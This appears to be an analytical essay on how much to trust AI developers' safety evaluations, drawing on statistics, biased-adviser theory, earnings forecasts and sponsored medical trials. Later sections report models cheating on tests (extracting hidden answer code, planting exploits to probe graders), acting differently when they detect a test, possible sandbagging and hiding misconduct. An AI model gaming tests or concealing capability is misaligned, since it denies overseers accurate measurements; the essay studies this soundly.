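His main example is a search through 100,000 genetic variants for perhaps ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. The study has a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A positive result raises the probability that a given variant matters from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. If researchers turn 10% of their negative results into positive ones, the probability rises only to 4.4 in 10,000. When real effects are rarer, bias produces a larger share of the apparent discoveries. A reader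 who thinks very few AI models have some extreme capability should worry about overstatement for the same reason.

Better tests can't fully make up for this. In a later exchange, Ioannidis (2007, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*) gave the highest credence a finding can reach when the test makes almost no errors as 1 − u/(R + u), where R is the odds of a real effect before the study and u is the overstatement rate. For a reader who starts at 20%, R is 0.25. Even a perfect test could not then raise their credence above 56% if the overstatement rate is 0.2, or above 83% if it is 0.05.

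In a 2007 critique that shares the original's title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, the statisticians Goodman and Greenland objected that the model builds in part of its own conclusion by making every study look weak. Ioannidis replied that his equations accept any level of statistical strength and that he had never claimed no study could be convincing. The criticism is still useful to anyone who borrows the formulas, because sorting all results into alarms and reassurances treats a score barely over the threshold the same as a working attack on a hardened browser. Harmless models would produce the working attack far less often, so f should be lower for it, and o probably should be too, since a working attack is hard to fake.

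Medical researchers usually want a positive finding, and Ioannidis judged that "reverse bias", where scientists miss or bury real effects, was probably less common, though he knew of no good large-scale evidence. An AI developer that finds danger in its own model seems to face the opposite pressure. If so, concealment should be a bigger problem than overstatement, but even a low rate of overstatement is enough to matter.

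Ioannidis also showed that a single positive result is weaker evidence when many studies are run, even without bias. System cards report dozens of tests. If a developer honestly runs ten independent tests like the one in the example on a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A reader who learns only that at least one of the ten raised an alarm should be about 38% confident that the model is harmful, compared with 78% if the alarm came from a single test.

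### Calvert's biased adviser

In the table, an alarm from a developer with a motive to hide danger is at best as good as one from an honest developer. In *The value of biased information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert gave a reason to think it can be better. Calvert modeled a decision maker who relies on imperfect advice and wants only to choose well. Biased advice in this model is no easier to get and no more pleasant to hear than other advice. Even so, Calvert found reasonable conditions under which the decision maker should consult advisers who share their leaning.

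Biased advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's bias. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this idea to three historical foreign policy decisions. It argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a proposal could do in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot. If an official who always favours intervention advises against one, the leader can infer that something is badly wrong with the plan.

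*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) puts this into simple algebra. It adds game theory to Calvert's set-up, so that the adviser and the policy maker each respond to the other. The policy maker is considering a project whose value is partly uncertain. The uncertain part is equally likely to lie anywhere between −t and +t, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser also has a private liking for the project, a, and recommends it whenever the uncertain part plus a is at least zero. On average, the uncertain part is then (t − a)/2 after a "yes" and −(t + a)/2 after a "no".

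If t = 10, a neutral adviser (a = 0) says yes half the time, and their advice shifts the policy maker's estimate by 5 in either direction. An adviser with a = 6 opposes the project only if the uncertain part is below −6, which happens one time in five. A "no" from this adviser is rarer because of their bias, so it lowers the estimate by 8 rather than 5, while a "yes" raises it by only 2.

A developer that wants to release its model resembles the second adviser if it announces danger only when the danger is severe. Its alarm would then be stronger evidence of severe danger than an honest developer's alarm, which might concern a mild one. In the table, danger is either present or absent, so concealment removes findings at random and this effect does not appear.

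*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a review of theories of slanted news, separates distortion, where an outlet misreports or hides what it found, from filtering, where it has to condense a lot of information and leans one way in doing so. A newspaper endorsement, for example, filters by reducing everything the editors know about two candidates to one name. A distorted report is never more informative than a truthful one, whichever reader it reaches. Filtered reports have no such ranking, and the best lean depends on the decision the reader faces.

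A developer's verdict that a model is over or under a threshold is a summary of the same kind. Calvert's advantage applies if the developer sets a high bar for alarm and keeps it the same from one model to the next, and if the reader has some idea where the bar is. It doesn't apply if the developer hides findings haphazardly.

### When a source with the opposite lean is worse

Calvert's result also bears on whom a reader should listen to. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, used a simplified version of it in a laboratory experiment. To apply it to the AI example, suppose a developer has a test that never errs and never invents danger, but passes off 30% of dangerous models as safe. A reader who starts with a 20% credence that a model is dangerous, and believes whatever the developer reports, will judge 94% of models correctly.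 Suppose instead that the reader listens to a campaign group that reports every dangerous model but also condemns 30% of harmless ones. Its alarm raises the reader's credence only to 45%, so they would still bet on safety and be right 80% of the time, the same as if they had ignored the group.

Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, made the general point that an adviser with a low threshold for recommending the alternative is of little use to someone already inclined against it. But Suen also argued that people who sensibly choose like-minded advisers will mostly hear their views confirmed, and their opinions can drift apart from other people's.

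The choice reverses if sources can withhold the truth but never say anything false. Suppose one source discloses the truth about 90% of harmless models and 70% of dangerous ones, and another discloses it about 70% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones. A reader who assumes a model is harmless whenever the source is silent judges 94% of models correctly with the first source and 98% with the second. It therefore matters a good deal whether a biased developer gives false reassurance or stays silent.

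People find it hard to judge which source to believe. Charness and colleagues paid participants to guess a hidden state, showed them exactly how each source behaved, and let them pick one. Choosing the source that leaned towards what they already thought was as common as following the best rule. Those who picked the better source improved on their starting guesses about seven times as much as those who picked the worse one. The states were only colours, so wishful thinking can't explain the mistakes. Many participants gave careful but wrong arguments for their choices, which is a reason to distrust a quick intuition about whose bad news to believe.

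Voters seem to understand that predictable advice carries little information. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that newspaper endorsements swayed readers less when a left-leaning paper endorsed a Democrat or a right-leaning paper endorsed a Republican. In the 2000 presidential election, according to Brown University (2011), the *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore and the *Dallas Morning News* endorsement of George W. Bush each won over less than 1% of readers, while surprising endorsements by the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Denver Post* had the largest effects. This is evidence about what persuades people, but it can't tell us whether the surprising endorsements deserved more belief, because an endorsement has no correct answer to check it against.

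### Why not just judge the evidence?

One objection to all of this is that a reader should examine the evidence about a model and forget about the company's motives. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page accompanying a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that people should look at the technology and ignore the press releases, because whether executives profit from talk of danger has no effect on whether the danger is real. It adds that researchers with no company to promote were giving warnings years before these firms existed. The page concedes that a profit motive tells people "a little" about how far to trust the executives.

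The objection is right about the danger itself, because motive affects only c and o in the formulas, not the starting credence of 20%. It is also right about evidence that a reader can fully inspect. Suppose the developer conceals half its findings of danger and overstates a fifth of its clean tests, so that its announcement of danger alone raises credence to only 32%. If the reader then sees the raw results and confirms that the test did find danger, c and o no longer matter, and credence rises to 78%, but no higher, because the test can still be wrong.

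The problem arises when readers can't examine the evidence themselves. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman says only true things but leaves some out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. A buyer who can't examine the box and count all the signs for and against a diamond has to consider why the salesman mentioned that sign and not others.

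A follow-up essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, uses a coin weighted to land two times in three on either heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter picked those three flips at random, the report favours the heads-weighted coin by 8 to 1. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the same report favours the tails-weighted coin by 16 to 1. A reader who considers only the reported flips can't tell which coin the report favours, because that depends on how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

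System cards are only partly open to inspection. They report many scores, but readers seldom see the runs that the developer left out. The developer's motives matter to the extent that readers can't see its choices. Suppose outsiders could catch three in four invented alarms before the public heard them. For a developer that conceals half its findings, the effective overstatement rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and credence after an alarm would rise from 32% to 56%, even though the developer's motives hadn't changed.

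How much a reader can check also depends on their expertise. A specialist in browser security can learn a lot from a technical account of an attack, and once they have followed it, they have little reason to care who wrote it. Most people can check little of the same account, so they have to rely on what they know about the company, or on a specialist whose own interests they then have to consider.

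## Is bad news from an interested source more reliable in other fields?

A reader can apply the probability model to a developer's concealment and overstatement rates, but nobody knows those rates for AI. There are only a few developers, and outsiders can rarely tell afterwards which of their results were right. Other fields have hundreds or thousands of cases, and for company earnings the true figures are known within months.

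Researchers in these fields haven't always distinguished whether people believe bad news more readily from whether they are right to. If a share price drops sharply after a gloomy forecast, investors evidently believed it, but only the company's later earnings can show whether they should have.

### Audiences do believe it more

Psychologists have used invented speakers to test whether people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had people read an argument about how powerful the courts should be, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him. When he argued for stronger ones, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

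Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, gave students a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech changed more minds when the politician had a background in business, or was addressing business supporters, than when the students expected him to take that side. The experiment distinguished the suspicion that a speaker's background has distorted what he knows from the suspicion that his audience discourages him from saying what he thinks. A developer's test results raise similar questions of accuracy and sincerity. But the psychologists wrote the speech themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people who argue against their own interests are usually right.

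Evidence from real decisions is similar, as newspaper endorsements sway readers more when they are surprising. Knight and Chiang used surveys of 32,014 people during the 2000 and 2004 US presidential campaigns, along with endorsements from 166 newspapers in 2000 and 212 in 2004. They compared readers surveyed before their paper's endorsement with other readers of the same paper surveyed after it, and estimated each paper's lean from its readers' politics and its ownership. On this measure, the *New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000. Even the most surprising endorsements that year won over only about 3% of readers. When the researchers estimated the effects of an endorsement and of its surprise separately, only the surprise seemed to matter.

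The estimates are fairly fragile because only 12% of the respondents answered after their newspaper's endorsement. When the researchers analysed the two elections separately, they found a statistically clear effect only for 2004.

Investors behave in much the same way. Many companies forecast their earnings per share for the year, and investors treat a forecast as good or bad news depending on whether it is above or below the average of stock analysts' forecasts. Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that bad-news forecasts always moved share prices. Good-news forecasts did so only when the company added statements that investors could later verify, such as forecasts of its revenue or particular expenses, and not just general optimistic comments. Managers seem to know this, since they added verifiable statements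 more often to good news than to bad, but made general comments roughly as often with both.

Kiplinger's *Bad News on Earnings?* reports that a negative earnings forecast can push a share price down by as much as 10%, while a positive one raises it by only 2%. Part of this gap may reflect bigger surprises in the negative forecasts. But analysts also treat the two kinds of forecast differently. *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller, 2009), a review of the research, describes a study of companies in financial trouble, whose managers tended to forecast too optimistically. Analysts ignored these companies' good-news forecasts but responded to their bad ones, sometimes too strongly.

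### Investors are not clearly right to

Researchers long took investors' reactions as evidence that bad-news forecasts really were more credible. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, pointed out that earlier studies had not checked whether these forecasts were more precise or less biased. They compared 955 annual forecasts, which 600 companies had published between 1996 and 2000, with the earnings the companies later reported. On average, the companies published these forecasts 191 days before the end of the financial year.

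Both kinds of forecast were too optimistic on average. The good-news forecasts overshot actual earnings by 1.5% of the share price, and the bad-news forecasts by 1.8%. For a company with $50 shares, that is 75 cents and 90 cents of annual earnings per share. The difference was small enough to be chance, but there was certainly no sign that bad news was less biased. (This is a comparison of average errors. Bad-news forecasts could still have been closer to the truth case by case, if their errors varied less.)

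Investors nevertheless treated good and bad news differently. Rogers and Stocken used a company's finances, its industry and other visible facts to predict how far each forecast would miss. Investors discounted the predictable part of the error within days after good news, but initially took bad news at face value. Share prices then moved in the direction of the predicted error over roughly the next 30 trading days, so investors seem to have noticed it eventually. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that people do perceive bad news as more credible, but he called the academic case for believing it "not well-founded".

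The same study gives a better guide to when forecasts go wrong. Managers of companies in financial trouble have reason to promise a recovery, because investors might otherwise replace them. Their forecasts were more optimistic than those of healthy companies, but mainly where earnings were hard to predict and outsiders would struggle to tell a slanted forecast from an unlucky one. Rogers and Stocken measured this difficulty using signs such as disagreement among analysts and swings in past forecasting errors. The combined effect of distress and difficulty had a t-statistic of 8.98, and values beyond about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

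Companies that had overshot in earlier forecasts were slightly more likely to do so again, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. This may be partly because more than a third of the forecasts had no earlier one to compare with.

### Some bad news pays

Companies in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales, had the opposite bias. When earnings were hard to predict, their forecasts were more pessimistic than those of companies facing more competition (t = −3.30). Rogers and Stocken had expected this because a dominant company has a lot to lose from new competitors, and a gloomy forecast can make its market look less attractive to them.

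A company may benefit from publishing a pessimistic forecast even if its share price falls, because it may gain more from deterring potential competitors than it loses on the stock market. Managers usually want the share price to rise, so an outsider who considers only that price would mistake the forecast for a statement against interest.

Managers can also benefit personally from bad news. Stock options let an executive buy shares later, usually at the price on the day the company grants the option, so a low price that day makes the option more valuable. Research covered in Miller's review found that companies tended to publish bad-news forecasts before these grants and hold back good news until afterwards. The bad news may still have been true, but the managers had less reason to avoid announcing it, so their announcement is weaker evidence that they believed it.

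CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Managers Bias Earnings Forecasts in Response to Current Earnings Surprises?* (2019) reports that when a company announces unusually good results, its managers tend to publish an overly pessimistic forecast alongside them, possibly because modest expectations are easier to beat next time. This was more common where managers could slant a forecast unnoticed and where they had more reason to worry about their careers. As in the older study, investors did not fully recognize the bias at first but corrected for it as later news arrived.

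Even when a source gains nothing from giving bad news, doing so may harm it less than it seems. According to Miller's review, share prices react more strongly to poor results when a company hasn't warned investors beforehand, even after the researcher allowed for the fact that companies with the worst news are more likely to warn. A company that issues a gloomy forecast would therefore have suffered some of the damage anyway, perhaps in a worse form. Justice Ginsburg made the same point about Harris's confession.

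### An admission can be too mild

Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 per share, while its managers privately expect 60 cents but announce a forecast of 80 cents. Investors believe the forecast because managers don't like announcing bad news. The managers do expect earnings to disappoint, but by 40 cents per share, twice the 20 cents they have admitted.

Research on company forecasts suggests that managers regularly understate bad news. In *Litigation Risk and the Optimism in Long-horizon Management Forecasts of Bad News*, Hurwitz (2012) found that bad-news forecasts were more optimistic than good-news ones, and that this optimism increased with a company's risk of being sued. Shareholders may sue over an optimistic forecast of good news if the company later disappoints them. Hurwitz argues that an honest forecast is the greater danger when the news is bad, because it is more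 likely to trigger a lawsuit immediately. Managers can reduce that risk by admitting only part of the problem.

In a later article, *The understatement of large negative earnings news in managers' annual guidance*, Hurwitz (2017) found that managers' forecasts of particularly bad news were systematically too optimistic, especially at companies in financial distress or at greater risk of litigation. The bias was weaker where company insiders had been selling more shares than they bought, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers softened the news to sell shares at a better price. Hurwitz concluded that they softened it because they were afraid of lawsuits or of losing their jobs.

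This seems to conflict with Rogers and Stocken, who found no clear difference between the average errors of good-news and bad-news forecasts, but the dates may explain why. Hurwitz's 2012 results hold only after Regulation FD, a US rule from 2000 that requires companies to give forecasts to the public rather than to selected analysts or institutions. Rogers and Stocken's data end in 2000. Their older forecasts also show a trace of the pattern, since bad-news forecasts tended to overstate earnings more when the news was worse.

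In 2012 Hurwitz found signs that investors correctly allowed for the difference in bias, but in 2017 she found signs that they did not. Her explanation for the bias has also changed. Kiplinger, writing about an earlier version of the research, quotes her as saying that the threat of litigation makes good-news forecasts more cautious and has no effect on bad-news ones. In the dissertation, the threat makes bad-news forecasts more optimistic and does not affect good-news ones. Bad-news forecasts are too optimistic in every version, but the reason is less certain.

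The pattern may also hold only for forecasts that companies make well before the end of the year. Miller cites some evidence that when a company gives bad news about the near future, investors overreact that day and the share price corrects over the following quarter.

Knowing that an admission is unreliable doesn't tell readers whether to expect something better or worse than what the company admitted. They also need to know which way the source was trying to push them. Kiplinger suggested that because bad-news forecasts are less reliable, a steep fall in the share price after one is probably an overreaction. But if the forecasts err by being too optimistic, the price should fall further than the announced figure alone would justify. Hurwitz says in the same article that when the price drops more than the news seems to warrant, the market is probably right.

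The simple probability model misses this kind of error because it includes only alarms and reassurances. A company that admits to half its shortfall raises a correct alarm but understates the size of the problem. An investor who asks only whether the shortfall is real won't notice that it is larger than reported.

### Sponsors' results in medicine

Medicine is the closest parallel to AI developers testing their own models, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored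 ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

The usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies looked about as sound as the others on most measures, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions were only 0.83 times as likely to agree with their results. For AI, this is a reason to worry about how a developer gets from a test score to the judgement that its model falls below a threshold, even when the test is well run.

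Some of the gap in results could arise without bias, because a company may not pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail, so the drugs in sponsored trials may be better than average. Cochrane nevertheless attributes the gap to bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that companies funded alone (92%), and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). These figures probably overstate how often sponsored trials favour the sponsor in general, since doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

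By contrast, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a comparison of cardiovascular trials, found no link between company involvement and the size of a treatment's measured effect. But companies had funded 88% of these trials, leaving too few others for a good comparison.

This research is mostly about good news, and it supports some suspicion of good news from sponsors. It doesn't test whether the unfavourable results that sponsors publish are especially accurate. Those results are less common, as we would expect if sponsors hide some of them, but hiding some would by itself leave the published ones only as trustworthy as anyone else's. For harmful side effects, the closest equivalent to dangerous capabilities, Cochrane found only four papers to combine. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results, but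 the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so they could be either much less or much more likely to do so.

### What carries over to AI

Investors demanded supporting detail for good news but accepted bad news without it, although the bad news was no less biased. Unlike these investors, readers of system cards should also want the details behind an alarming result, such as how the test worked and who else has seen the raw results.

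An AI developer may also understate bad news, publishing an alarming result that is true but milder than what its staff believe, for much the same reasons that a manager announces 80 cents rather than 60. OpenAI first gave Astra a precautionary designation and later found that it was Critical. That change is as consistent with unfinished testing as with an attempt to soften bad news. In either case, a reader who took the first statement as the full extent of the danger would have been wrong.

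Companies in concentrated industries have exaggerated bad news about themselves when their audience gave them a reason to, so bad news from an interested source isn't always reliable. Whether AI developers have a comparable reason depends on their customers, investors and regulators, which can't be determined from evidence about product markets in the 1990s.

The biggest difference is that somebody eventually checks an earnings forecast. The company has to publish its actual earnings, auditors examine them, and anyone can compare them with the forecast. Managers who knowingly publish a false forecast risk prosecution for fraud, and Rogers and Stocken mention the "liar's discount", a lower share price for companies that analysts have stopped trusting. They also cite earlier work that found no bias in forecasts from companies that were about to raise money, when the threat of lawsuits is severe.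 Miller describes evidence that managers adjust their accounts to meet their own forecasts, so even this check is imperfect. But forecasts were most biased where outsiders had the most trouble detecting the bias.

Many claims about dangerous AI capabilities are much harder to check than any of these forecasts. Outside testers can try to reproduce a cyberattack in a controlled setting, and a software maker can confirm that a flaw exists. But no one will let a novice try to make a biological weapon to find out whether a model really helps. If no attack happens, the developer may have exaggerated the danger, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have made a serious attempt. An earnings report shows whether a forecast was right, but a developer that overstated this danger might never be shown to be wrong, and one that understated it might be shown to be wrong only if somebody used the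 model to cause a disaster.

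## How much can a reassuring test result show, whatever the tester's motive?

If a model breaks into a hardened browser during a test, its developer learns that the model can do it, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those tools, those instructions and that many tries. Someone else may later get it to succeed. This is one reason to give more weight to alarming results than to reassuring ones, even when the developer has no motive to mislead anyone.

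Successes can also mislead. The model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra, it may have cheated, or the scenario may be too artificial to predict anything. But testers can examine a success, for instance by rerunning an exploit to check that it works. A failure gives them much less to examine, because a model that lacks a skill and a model that needed a better prompt can fail in the same way.

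A test that often misses danger can weaken a reassurance as much as dishonesty does. Suppose the test in the earlier example caught only 40% of dangerous models (s = 0.4) instead of 70%. Out of 1,000 models, an honest developer would issue 880 reassurances, and 120 of them (14%) would be about dangerous models. That is nearly as bad as the result for a developer that ran the better test but concealed half its findings, where 130 of 910 reassurances would be about dangerous models.

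### Getting a model to do its best

Testers can raise a model's score on the same task, for example by improving its scaffolding, the software that lets it run code, use tools or keep notes. In the 2026 example from Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, a different set-up more than doubled the speedup that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collected some larger gaps. Meta had reported that its tests ruled out dangerous hacking abilities in one of its models. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought the model was not dangerous, but that Meta's tests had given no good reason to believe this.

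In another case, Anthropic tested its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was about ten times the gain from the new model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman also admits to cherry-picking the examples, so they show how large the gap can get but not its usual size.

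A test result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that succeeds one time in ten looks weak if it gets a single try, but with ten independent tries it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, reasoning that somebody could probably improve such a model easily. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic later allowed only one try.

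Whether it is fairer to count success on the first attempt or over many attempts depends on the danger. An attacker who wants to break into a computer can often try hundreds of times and see at once which attempt worked. Someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before noticing, so the success rate on a first attempt is more relevant there.

Testers can also train the model further on the kind of task they are testing. Anthropic (2025) tried this on a small scale for its first report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a catastrophe. In one test, Claude Opus 4 had to do an ordinary job while secretly completing a harmful side task. Neither prompting nor extra training produced competent sabotage. Anthropic still wrote that it was "not highly confident" in its elicitation, and that more work on the prompts might noticeably improve performance.

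Anthropic described the later Opus 4.6's result on the same kind of test as an approximate upper limit on what the model could do. METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) because it expected more training to raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. Someone reading only the system card could not have known about either problem.

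### Eleven hours or 270

Scoring rules can matter as much as elicitation. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

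METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and it published the result of each choice.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model did the same things in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. A developer that published only the lowest figure would be following the tester's normal method and could sound reassuring.

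There is a case for each rule. Failing a model that steals the answer makes sense for customers, who want a model that does the work. But stealing the answer takes skill, and a reader worried about hacking should not want that skill scored as zero. Counting the theft as success credits the model with a long task it never did. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between the two, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

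METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in what models can do. That judgement seems sensible, but the reassurance did not come from the measurement METR had set out to make.

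### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

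The simplest way to measure whether a model notices it is being tested is to count how often it mentions the test, but a model can notice without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the model before it. Other analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use anyway.

Anthropic now also has an investigator review each test conversation using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the latest rates from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. That model scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for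 Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card offers almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Readers can therefore tell from the 43% rate that there is a problem, but not how far to discount the results.

An informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. This may not reflect a real improvement in honesty, because Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed scoring system when given an ordinary coding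 task. The work took a couple of days and used only one task for the main comparison, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

Cheating concerns how a model behaves, while dangerous capability evaluations measure what it can do. A model could distort these evaluations by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi raised this possibility when GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, though more from general worry than because of the scores. Nobody has shown that it happened. Sandbagging would lower the score, since a model can hide a skill but cannot fake a working exploit. The results would then be more reassuring than they should be, as they are when a model behaves well because it has noticed a test.

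Anthropic's 2025 report gives good reasons to think Opus 4 was not faking its unreliability. The company had trained the model hard to perform reliably, so a model pretending to be unreliable would have had to keep up the pretence despite that training. Pretending would also have reduced the model's influence, because Anthropic gives unreliable models less to do. And its weaknesses fitted a gradual trend across earlier models, which would be an odd coincidence if it were faking them. But Anthropic expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to deliberately defeat many of its checks.

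OpenAI found its model Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and told METR. METR took this as a good sign, because a company that catches clumsy misconduct would probably catch worse. If a future model showed much less of it, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. This makes it hard for a developer to show that it really has fixed the problem, because a model that had learned to hide misconduct would produce similar clean results. To tell these cases apart, METR says, outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which a normal test before release doesn't give them.

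### Tests that every new model passes

A test is saturated when new models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose 99% of dangerous models would pass an easy biology quiz, but only 20% of harmless ones would. A harmless model is then 80 times as likely to fail as a dangerous one, so a failure is about as reassuring as a test result gets. Once models improve and 97% of harmless ones pass too, a pass barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous, and failures, which used to provide the reassurance, become rare.

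Easy tests were useful for ruling out danger, but models have been saturating them. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one biology benchmark was saturated and could no longer rule anything out. Stein-Perlman noticed that for Claude 4, the company did not repeat the warning and simply stated that its models were below the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability.

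The research group Epoch AI found that about 40% of the biological risk tests in Anthropic's reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's were sets of questions with fixed answers, which a computer can mark. These tests are the easiest to compare between companies and over time. A developer that runs out of them has to turn to experts' opinions, small trials and staff surveys, which are harder for outsiders to interpret.

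Anthropic has become less certain of its conclusions. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader who sees only "below CB-2" in a table would miss this drop in confidence.

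### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Quizzes can't show whether a person with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little experience of such work, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

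Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Staff told them what to achieve, but not how to do it or which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. So few people finished the sequence that the researchers later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered people's chances of success by about a quarter, made no difference,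 or more than doubled them.

The result makes an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times on this kind of task unlikely, at least for those models and users. AI also did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 people who had access to it did not finish the core sequence.

The null result does not rule out a moderate effect. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Such a trial would find no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. For a reader who knows only that the difference was not significant, the likelihood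 ratio in favour of no effect is therefore about 1.5 over a doubling and about 3.5 over a tripling.

Completion rates also don't capture some signs that the AI helped. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which might matter for someone with more than eight weeks.

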